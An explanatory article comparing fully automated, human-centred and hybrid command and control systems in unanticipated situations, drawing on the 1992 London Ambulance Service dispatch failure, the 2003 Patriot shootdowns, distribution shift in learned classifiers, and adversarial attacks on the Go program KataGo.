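# How fully automated, human-centred and hybrid command and control systems cope with unanticipated situations

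## What command and control systems decide, and what makes them brittle

Command and control (C2) is the process in which a responsible person or organisation assesses a situation, decides what to do, issues orders and monitors their execution. The term and most of the research come from the armed forces, but ambulance dispatchers do the same kind of work when they choose which crew to send to a call. A C2 system consists of the people, procedures, networks and equipment used to do this. Software now does a growing share of the work, and designers disagree about how much to automate, because software and people tend to fail in different ways when something happens that nobody planned for.

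Command and control (C2) has no settled definition. *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study for the UK Ministry of Defence, treats it as an adaptive "socio-technical system", which includes people and the organisation as well as equipment. Doctrine also distinguishes command from control. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) defines command as the authoritative act of making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action through direction and feedback. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar view of command from Australian doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Software can take over much of the decision-making but not the accountability, so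 even a fully automated system has a commander, the person who switched it on and set its limits.

### One decision, stage by stage

Suppose a missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away, flying towards the airfield at 600 kilometres an hour. The aircraft does not reply to the electronic identification signal, and the crew has six minutes before it reaches the airfield.

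Sensing is detecting the aircraft, and assessment is judging whether it is an attacker, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or an airliner off its route. Option generation produces possible plans, called courses of action, each of which states who does what, where, when and with which resources. The battery could fire at once, fire at 20 kilometres, challenge the pilot by radio, or ask for a fighter to go and look. Evaluation compares these options, choice picks one, and execution carries it out. Monitoring tracks whether the aircraft turns away or answers late, and the results feed back into assessment.

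Evaluation is the easiest stage to reduce to arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *D* the damage if a hostile aircraft gets through, and *W* the harm of shooting down a harmless one. If the missile always hits, firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W* and holding fire has an expected harm of *pD*, so firing is better when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If the designers rate a wrongful shooting as nine times worse than a successful attack, the battery should fire only when *p* is above 0.9. A formula that a planner uses to score candidate plans is called an objective function. A computer can apply it instantly and consistently, but someone must first choose *W* and *D* and decide that "hostile or harmless" covers the possibilities.

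The table shows who typically does each stage in four kinds of system. A pre-programmed system decides by rules, thresholds or an objective that its designers wrote before use. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated experience. In a human-centred system, people assess, generate options and decide, while machines supply information. A hybrid system divides these tasks between people and machines.

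| Stage | Pre-programmed | Learned | Human-centred | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Machine | Machine | Machine, plus reports from people | Machine, plus reports from people |
| Assessment | Fixed rules on speed, height and reply | Trained classifier | Operators read the display | Machine proposes a label, operator confirms or changes it |
| Option generation | List written in advance | Responses acquired in training | Staff think of options | Either side adds options |
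| Evaluation | Written formula | Learned scoring | Staff judgement | Machine scores, staff weigh what the score leaves out |
| Choice | Best score | Best score | Commander | Commander, or machine within the commander's limits |
| Execution | Automatic | Automatic | Crew, on order | Automatic or crew |
| Monitoring | Machine, against thresholds | Machine | Crew | Machine alerts, crew checks |

Real systems do not always fit this table. Some learned systems go straight from sensor data to action, without producing a list of options that anyone could inspect. The columns can also overlap, because "pre-programmed" and "learned" describe where a machine's behaviour comes from, whereas "human-centred" and "hybrid" describe who does the work. A hybrid may therefore contain fixed rules, a trained model or both.

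### How much the machine does, and who can stop it

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual vocabulary for such divisions of labour. It groups the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which designers can automate to a different degree. It measures the degree on a ten-point scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program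 calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

Because the level is set separately for each function, an operator can approve every launch and still depend on an assessment that the machine made alone. The missile battery, for example, could work at level 5 for the launch and near level 10 for the analysis. The operator would then see a symbol marked "hostile" but never the radar returns behind it. More broadly, Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

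Three supervisory roles follow from the scale. A person "in the loop" must approve each action. A person "on the loop" watches and may veto or override. With the person "out of the loop", the machine acts without anyone taking part in the individual decision. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) treats the line between approval and veto as the crucial one. With the battery, for example, an unanticipated situation is likely to leave the operator confused, busy or cut off. An approval system would then hold its fire, while a veto system would launch.

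Writers use these terms differently. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, use "on the loop" for a person who controls only the planning of the autonomous part. They use the older terms "management by consent" for approval and "management by exception" for veto. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, covers any system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That wording also covers a battery whose operator holds a veto, because the battery can fire if the operator does nothing.

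Sharma and Pursiainen add the role of a person "in command", who sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, and they match the roles to tasks in power grids and other infrastructure. In their scheme, the machine alone balances electrical load within milliseconds, because no person could act in time. A person must approve each high-consequence step in restoring service after a failure, and people are in command during an unexpected crisis. An organisation may use all of these arrangements at once or switch between them. The scheme is a proposal based on standards, law and crisis research, not on an experiment.

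### What brittleness is

A brittle system performs well within the conditions it was designed for and fails abruptly outside them. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) gives four causes of brittleness in airline flight planning that also fit C2 closely. Designers cannot anticipate every scenario that will arise in use. They may also deliberately oversimplify their model of the task because of cost, time or the limits of the technology. They may fail to foresee how their own system will behave in certain situations, or fail to implement the design they intended.

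Better testing can catch programming errors, and designers can record what they deliberately leave out. Missing scenarios are harder to address because a test plan covers only what its writers thought of. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues expected models of any complex real-world task to be incomplete, whether the software used optimisation or an expert system's rules. Learned systems face a similar problem, called distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. The typical "safety valve", as Smith, McCoy and Layton call it, is a person who makes the final decision, but their trials with dispatchers and pilots showed that a poor recommendation can lead that person to make a poor decision.

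The opposite of brittleness is graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually as conditions move away from those the system was designed for. The operator can then notice trouble while there is still time to act. A brittle system's performance holds steady up to some threshold and then drops abruptly. Both kinds of system may score equally well on every test below that threshold, so a good record in familiar conditions is little evidence that a system isn't brittle.

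Automation can turn a gradual problem into a sudden one. Cowen and Williams describe an unmanned boat that has to hold a position from which to launch its payload. Seaweed fouls the propeller, and the software compensates by adding engine power. Everything looks normal until the engine has no more power to add. They propose that the software report how hard it is compensating, and how quickly that is changing, while it hands back some of its control, so that the operator learns of the problem earlier.

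### Four kinds of unanticipated situation

An unanticipated situation is one that the designers did not provide for and that the training data, if any, did not represent. In SAIL-ON, its programme on the subject, the US research agency DARPA defined novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world, according to *NovPhy* (2023). Novelty in this sense is relative to a model, so the same event may be new to the software but familiar to a sergeant who has seen it before.

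*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies the programme's eight-level hierarchy, which sorts novelty by the part of the world that changes, from single objects up to rules, goals and events. A coarser division is enough for comparing C2 systems.

The simplest case is an input outside the expected range. Chadwick and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated mission in which software flies a fighter against an ammunition store protected by two missile launchers. The software succeeds while the launchers' range stays constant, but when the range increases, the launchers shoot the fighter down. The software does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which are also shot down. The size of the change matters too. A missile that flies 51 kilometres when the model allows for 50 is technically novel but probably harmless, so Chadwick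 and colleagues set versions of the test at around 50, 55 and 60 kilometres.

A new combination of familiar conditions can be harder to spot, because each reading looks normal on its own. In the same scenario, the enemy might move a launcher close to an embassy. The software may have sound rules for attacking launchers and for sparing embassies, but no rule for which takes priority.

Goals can change too. Chadwick and colleagues imagine launcher crews who stop defending the store and try to destroy the fighter instead. They keep the software's own goal fixed because changing it would defeat the purpose of their experiment, but in practice a commander's aims change as well. For example, ambulance dispatch software may minimise the average time to arrival, which works well on an ordinary day. After a train crash, the service may want to hold some crews in reserve and send the rest where they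 can save the most lives, but the software will keep minimising arrival times until somebody changes its objective.

An opponent who adapts differs from all of these because the surprise is deliberate. During NATO's air campaign of 1999, Serbian forces unexpectedly used missiles with radar emission control, restricting their radar transmissions so that NATO aircraft had less to detect. Heavy anti-aircraft fire also made the aircraft fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find. Past frequencies are a poor guide to such events, because an opponent who discovers an assumption will look for ways to break it. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, therefore ask of any C2 problem how soon past tactics and learning go out of date. In one of their illustrations,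 planners could rely on their knowledge for two weeks, but probably not for more than a month.

### Speed and consistency against reinterpretation

The argument for automation rests on speed and consistency. Walsh and colleagues list operational tempo, the rate at which a force must plan, replan and execute, among the basic characteristics of a C2 problem. People are too slow for some tempos. Software also gives the same track the same score at any time of day.

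The argument for human control is that people can reframe a problem. Software using the formula above can keep revising *p*, but a person has to notice that the pilot may be defecting and that "hostile or harmless" was the wrong question. Sharma and Pursiainen credit people with this ability and with judgement about context and values, but warn that stress, overload and bias degrade human decisions in a crisis. Whether people reinterpret a situation correctly with the information and time they have is an empirical question.

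A fair comparison has to separate familiar cases from unanticipated ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine decides correctly in 98% of familiar cases and 30% of unanticipated ones, and a human team in 90% and 60%. The machine makes fewer errors overall unless more than about 21% of cases are unanticipated. If an error in an unanticipated case does ten times as much harm as one in a familiar case, the break-even point falls to about 2.6%. The choice between them then depends on how often surprises will come and how much harm they will do, neither of which anybody can measure well in advance.

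Experimenters can at least measure the two success rates. Chadwick and colleagues propose running a series of simulated battles and introducing the change partway through. A win scores 1, a failure scores 0, and software that recognises the change and aborts the mission scores 0.5. A hybrid system would have to stay close to the machine's success rate before the change and beat both the machine and the human team after it, within the time the situation allows.

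## How fixed rules and objectives fail outside their designers' assumptions

Designers write a pre-programmed system's rules months or years before the events it must handle, so a wrong assumption can remain unnoticed in the software until it affects a decision. Some of these systems classify objects, for example as missiles or aircraft, and others rank plans.

### How a rule-based classifier decides

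The designers of the missile battery described earlier might want it to recognise an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. Their rule could apply that label to anything that flies faster than 250 metres a second, descends, heads within 10 degrees of the radar and does not answer the electronic identification signal. The software compares each measurement with its threshold to get a yes or a no, and applies the label if all four answers are yes. Another rule then ties the label to an action, such as warning the crew or firing.

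The designers chose the variables and may have left out something important, such as an air base behind the radar that would explain why an aircraft is descending towards it. They also chose the thresholds, and looser ones catch more types of missile but also more aircraft. They assumed that friendly transponders would work, since the rule counts a missing transponder reply as a sign of hostility. The software also reduces each measurement to yes or no, which discards how far it was from the threshold, so a track at 251 metres a second counts the same as one at 600.

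Adding more conditions does not solve the problem, because *n* yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, which a test team could try one by one, but thirty give more than a billion, which would take 34 years at one test a second. Designers avoid writing a separate rule for each combination by mentioning only a few conditions in each rule. With 20 conditions, a rule that mentions only 4 covers 65,536 of the just over one million combinations and prescribes the same response to all of them. Designers can therefore easily write rules that cover every combination, but nobody can check that the prescribed response is right for each one.

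Many of those combinations will never occur, so the raw count overstates the work of testing. But if the designers missed even one condition, each combination they tested represents two situations, one with that condition and one without it, and the software responds identically to both.

### How a fixed-objective planner decides

A planner picks the candidate plan that scores highest on its objective function. Clare, Cummings and colleagues explain in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planners for unmanned vehicles are brittle because this function typically includes only the variables that designers identified at the outset, with weights that stay the same throughout the mission.

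Suppose a planner scores plans as 0.6 × value + 0.4 × timeliness, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers left out risk, when they should have subtracted 0.5 × risk from the score.

| | Value | Timeliness | Score as written | Risk | Score with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Plan B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

As written, the function gives plan A 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86 and plan B 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70, so the planner picks A. Including risk would lower A by 0.30 to 0.56 and B by 0.05 to 0.65, making B the better plan. Because the penalty is half the risk, B scores higher whenever A's risk exceeds B's by more than 0.32, which is twice A's original lead of 0.16.

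The planner cannot detect any of this. Plan A scores 0.86 whether its risk is 0 or 1, and appears well ahead of B. An analyst who varied the weights to test the result would be falsely reassured, because A beats B on both value and timeliness and so wins with any positive weights.

Adding a term for risk would fix this example, but someone would still have to choose its weight. With a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, plan A would win again, by 0.68 to 0.67. Letting operators adjust the weights during a mission helps only with variables that are already in the function. Clare and colleagues also cite the developers of a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network, who argued that a person's full objective is hard to write down in advance. People do not simply add up weighted factors, and they may have information that the algorithm lacks.

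### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service served about 6.8 million residents and received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Call takers wrote the details on paper forms, which a conveyor belt carried across the control room. An allocator chose an ambulance using radio reports and notes on each vehicle, and a dispatcher then contacted the crew by telephone or radio. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process. Managers wanted software that could handle simple cases in under a minute.

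South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes a dispatch rule under which software proposed the nearest ambulance recorded as available. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the incident, the call taker could send it without consulting an allocator. The software got each ambulance's position from an automatic vehicle location system and its status from buttons that the crew pressed on a terminal in the vehicle at each stage of a job.

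Sending the nearest free ambulance is a sensible rule, but it depends on knowing which ambulances are free and where they are. The design needed this information to be almost perfect at all times, and it wasn't. Radio signals failed in some parts of London, and radio channels clogged at shift changes, when crews all tried to log on at once. Crews forgot to press buttons during difficult jobs, pressed them in the wrong order, or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. An error in one formula left every 53rd vehicle in the fleet unidentified until October 1992. The inquiry team believed that most bad allocations came from wrong data about vehicles, not from errors in the allocation routine.

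Most of these faults had already appeared during nine months of piecemeal introduction. Staff had coped because they still had paper copies of each incident and an allocator, a radio operator and a dispatcher worked together on each of the city's three divisions. They could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override a poor proposal. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers took away the paper, rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, merged the three divisions into one and told staff to use only the computer's proposals. The computer system worked the same way before and after these changes.

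The morning began quietly, and staff kept up with the errors. As incidents increased, wrong records accumulated faster than anyone could correct them, and the errors began to cause more errors:

- The software sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent a distant one when a closer crew was free. That left fewer ambulances for the next call. The software also took longer to search for distant vehicles, so it slowed down as nearby ones ran out.
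- When a crew's status had not gone through the expected sequence, the software put the incident back on the waiting list, even though an ambulance had already gone.
- Each irregularity produced an exception message for staff to resolve. Unresolved messages generated further messages, and the lists grew until older items scrolled off the top of the screen. At one point staff cleared the whole queue to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.
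- Patients who were still waiting rang again. The extra calls tied up the call takers, and the average ringing time peaked at about 10 minutes.
- Delays and angry bystanders frustrated the crews, which may have led them to press buttons out of sequence or take other vehicles, and so to corrupt the records further.

Managers had also told staff to use voice radio as little as possible. This let more of the electronic dispatch messages through, but staff lost the conversations in which they would have noticed a wrong or duplicate dispatch.

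The inquiry found that the service carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than on an average day that October, and that the number of calls, after adjusting for repeat calls, was only 6% above average. These findings are inconsistent with Health Secretary Virginia Bottomley's statement of 28 October, which blamed "exceptional circumstances" (Hansard, 1992). The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* described lost calls and ambulances that took several hours to arrive. By the time the inquiry reported, however, no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance had caused a death.

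It is debatable whether this was an unanticipated situation. The project team knew about most of the individual faults, but nobody had worked out what they would do in combination. According to a written answer of 6 November in Hansard (1992), the developers had tested the components on dummy data. The inquiry team found that the developers had never tested the whole system together, and found no evidence that any test had included realistic location errors and communication failures.

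#### What manual working restored

On the afternoon of 27 October the control room went back to its earlier, partly manual method. Staff still took calls on the computer and used its gazetteer, an electronic index of places, to find the address. They then printed the details and contacted the ambulance station nearest the incident to find the best vehicle. This gave them information about where the ambulances were that didn't depend on the software's records. Stations could again choose which crew to send, and staff could clear up misunderstandings by radio. The inquiry team judged that this worked reasonably well for the following week, though part of the improvement came from extra call takers.

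The system then crashed shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, for an unrelated reason. Three weeks earlier a programmer had left in some code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system dispatched a vehicle, and the memory ran out. The backup server did not take over because the supplier had never set it up to work with the printers. Staff listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had not lost any calls, and switched entirely to paper. This programming error would have crashed the system even if every vehicle record had been correct, whereas the October collapse happened while the software was working as its designers had intended.

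### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and the other two these shootdowns.

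#### The Tornado

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun its descent. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to the identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they drew on many different missiles from around the world. The descending Tornado met them, and the crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery.

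The identification check should have prevented the mistake. The battery interrogated the aircraft using an encrypted signal called Mode 4 but received no reply. The inquiry board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit might not have displayed. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery lacked the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have replied in Mode 1 either.

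The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of traffic in the area. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

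#### The F/A-18

The second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent a repeat of the first. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto engagements. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, units responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders time for a second look.

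When a ballistic missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot it in the rush. There was no ballistic missile. In 2017 Hawley attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, but in his 2007 report he had described the aircraft as misclassified. The distinction matters because tighter classification criteria might separate an aircraft from a missile but would not necessarily remove a track created by interference.

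An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

#### Rules written for a different war

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the automatic mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile was hardly a concern. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly traffic. Early studies of Patriot, in which Hawley took part, supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's guidance when it introduced the system in 1984 was not to use that mode. The Army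 changed its practice after using Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley had argued against the change since 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but other investigators also found that Patriot's design did not suit the conditions in Iraq.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and considered such a design necessary for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were only nine ballistic missile engagements, compared with some 41,000 coalition flights. Under those conditions, a hypothetical classifier that caught every real missile and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 10,000 would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. In a raid of 100 missiles with 100 friendly flights in the air, the same classifier would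 almost never give a false warning. Designers who considered only such a raid could reasonably have told crews to trust it.

### Separating the rules from the training and the communications

Official accounts differ on the cause. US Central Command, whose findings appear in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin, in a statement in Hansard (2004), said no single cause was to blame. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that military accidents stem from flaws in how forces buy systems and develop software. The table separates the causes by type.

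| Type of cause | London, 26–27 October 1992 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that did not fit the conditions | Software relied on its vehicle records even when they were wrong | Missile criteria broad enough to include a descending aircraft | Automatic firing as soon as a launcher was ready |
| Bad or missing input | Wrong positions, late or missing status reports | No reply from the aircraft, Mode 1 codes not loaded | False missile track |
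| Communications | Overloaded radio channels, little voice contact | No direct link to headquarters | An order meant as "prepare" that had the effect of "fire" |
| Training and staffing | Incomplete training, too few call takers | Practice on generic threats, not on false alarms | Director unaware or forgetful of the batteries' mode |

Even with well-trained people and good communications, the software would still have labelled the Tornado a missile, because the aircraft was descending with a failed transponder and the classification criteria were broad. A better-informed crew might have rejected the label, and the Ministry of Defence board thought that a view of the wider airspace would have made this more likely. The criteria and the failed transponder therefore produced the error, while training and communications affected whether anyone caught it. Any one of several changes might have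 saved the aircraft, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages.

The London case is less clear-cut because poor training also corrupted the data. Managers repeatedly accused crews of misusing the system on purpose, but the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it was at most one of many factors. Even perfectly trained crews would have driven through areas without a signal. The inquiry team considered the location equipment about as accurate as any could be in a city like London, and wanted software that could cope with an occasional wrong position. The system was brittle because its design could not do this.

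Poor training can also leave operators unaware of a known weakness. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but that this information did not reach operator training or tactics. Crews with a minute to decide were therefore unprepared for the problem. The Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Its own board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills", which encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequately checking it.

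### Where fixed rules are still the right choice

Fixed rules have the advantage of being consistent and therefore predictable, so engineers can replay an incident, find the rule responsible and change it. The Tornado board, for example, found that the missile criteria were too broad and said they should have reflected the threat known to exist in Iraq. When a task involves only a few conditions, engineers can also test every combination. However, the London inquiry thought that conventional testing would probably have missed the memory fault behind the November crash, because the fault took three weeks of normal use to appear.

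Speed is a stronger argument for automation. Patriot units engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but their short range still made them somewhat demanding targets. Hawley, who criticises the automatic mode, accepts that these engagements are too complex and too quick for a person to control directly.

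Fixed rules suit intercepting ballistic missiles because a missile's path depends mostly on gravity and drag, which designers can model well in advance. This justifies automating the calculation of where and when to intercept, but not trusting the track itself, since the F/A-18 was lost while the system was in the mode intended for ballistic missiles. A second sensor could have checked the track without slowing the system to human speed, but according to the Defense Science Board, the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors did not exist in 2003.

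Speed is a weaker argument for automation when the task is identifying aircraft among heavy friendly traffic. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which is short but enough for a person to react, and waiting would probably have corrected the misidentification. But a crew that waits when the target is a real anti-radiation missile may lose the radar and their lives. The Defense Science Board still recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control, and it expected future wars to involve missile and air defence at the same time.

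Only some ambulance dispatch tasks suit fixed rules. Looking up an address is a narrow job, and the call taker can often check the result with the caller. Control room staff found the computerised call taking and gazetteer mostly reliable, and the London inquiry suggested bringing them back within months if they passed quality checks. Choosing an ambulance depends on information that may be out of date, and a mistake also affects the next patient. For this task, the inquiry team proposed that the software at first only make suggestions to human allocators. Call takers could send ambulances directly only after everyone had full confidence in those suggestions, and only when the vehicle was close, for example within 10 minutes of the incident.

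## How learned systems behave when conditions differ from training

Engineers train a learned system on examples they choose or in a simulator they build, and the training procedure adjusts the system until it performs well in training. The designers' assumptions are still present in the choice of examples or the design of the simulator. Because nobody writes down the system's decision rules, an engineer cannot look up the faulty rule after an accident and change it.

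### Why a low average error does not carry over

Suppose engineers want a learned classifier for the missile battery and have thousands of recorded tracks, each labelled with what the object turned out to be. The classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how wrong each answer is. Here a correct label scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, so the average loss is the error rate. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss over the recorded tracks.

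Let *P*(*x*) be the share of training cases that are of type *x*, *Q*(*x*) the share in actual operation, and ℓ(*x*) the classifier's average loss on that type. Its expected losses in training and in operation are:

*L*<sub>P</sub> = Σ *P*(*x*) ℓ(*x*)

*L*<sub>Q</sub> = Σ *Q*(*x*) ℓ(*x*)

Training lowers *L*<sub>P</sub>, the classifier's average loss under the training conditions *P*. It usually also lowers *L*<sub>Q</sub>, the average loss under the operating conditions *Q*, if *P* and *Q* are similar, but the training procedure doesn't use *Q*. A type of case that makes up 1% of the training cases can add at most 0.01 to *L*<sub>P</sub>, however badly the classifier handles it, so improving on that type can lower *L*<sub>P</sub> only slightly. A type that never occurs in training adds nothing to *L*<sub>P</sub>, and the loss on it could be anything from 0 to 1.

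In a numerical example limited to friendly aircraft, 1% of the aircraft in the training recordings do not answer the electronic identification signal. Once the enemy starts jamming, 30% do not answer. The table compares the error rates of two classifiers that training might have produced.

| | Aircraft that reply | Aircraft that do not | Overall in training | Overall under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
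| Classifier A | 2% | 40% | 2.4% | 13.4% |
| Classifier B | 3% | 10% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

Classifier A's expected loss is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0238 in training and 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.134 under jamming. Its error rate rises more than fivefold although the classifier has not changed. Training would favour A over B because A does better on the common cases, but B has the lower expected loss once more than about 3.2% of aircraft fail to reply. Engineers normally hold back some recordings for a final test, but these also come from *P*, so A would do better in that test too.

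In this example, only the frequency of each type changes. An event may also be of a type that was not in the recordings, or a familiar-looking track may now need a different answer, for instance when an enemy bomber starts flying an airliner's route.

For the simplest kind of shift, the increase in loss has a mathematical limit. If the losses on each type stay the same and lie between 0 and 1, *L*<sub>Q</sub> can exceed *L*<sub>P</sub> by at most the share of cases that would have to change type to turn *P* into *Q*. That share is 29% here, so A's error rate could not have risen above 31.4%. Calculating the limit requires knowing *Q*, which nobody knows in an unanticipated situation.

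More data helps only if it covers more kinds of situation. Walsh and colleagues point out that a simulator may supply unlimited high-quality samples from only a small part of what could happen. They found no simulator for locating and rescuing isolated personnel, and only dozens of past cases. They also found that models of physics are more mature than models of how an adversary behaves. A system trained in simulation is therefore likely to be weakest where an opponent has the most freedom to surprise it.

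### A superhuman Go program and its blind spot

The board game Go is well suited to testing how learned systems behave outside their training conditions, because its rules never change and a program's strength is easy to measure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had trained mostly on positions that two copies of it would reach. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. The amount of search per move is measured in "visits".

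Wang and colleagues trained an opponent by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and could make only legal moves. An early version won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too soon. A hand-written rule against premature passing stopped this, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games in a further test.

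The team then trained a new opponent against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness, which was that KataGo misjudged the safety of large groups of its own stones that formed a ring. The opponent steered games towards such positions and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when the program used 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays well above the best humans. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware.

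The opponent that beat KataGo was not a strong Go player, and human amateurs could beat it. KataGo was strong on average, but not in a kind of position that rarely arose in self-play. It had been widely used since 2019 without anyone known to have exploited this weakness, so years of good results had not revealed the problem.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave almost no warning of defeat. The estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. An operator who relied on such an estimate to decide when to step in would have done so too late. A later section discusses checks that compare a new situation with the training data, which are designed to avoid depending on the system's confidence in its own answer.

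#### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original opponent, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. But after further training, the opponent used a slightly different form of the attack to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

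In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the program learned from a succession of opponents. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original architecture caused the weakness. The table gives the win rates of newly trained opponents, including one result from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of the work.

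| Defence | Visits used by the defended program | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known weak positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on known weak positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the opponents it had already met. An opponent trained separately, with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The December 2023 network also had an unrelated weakness. It gave away two stones for no reason, and an opponent that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 visits.

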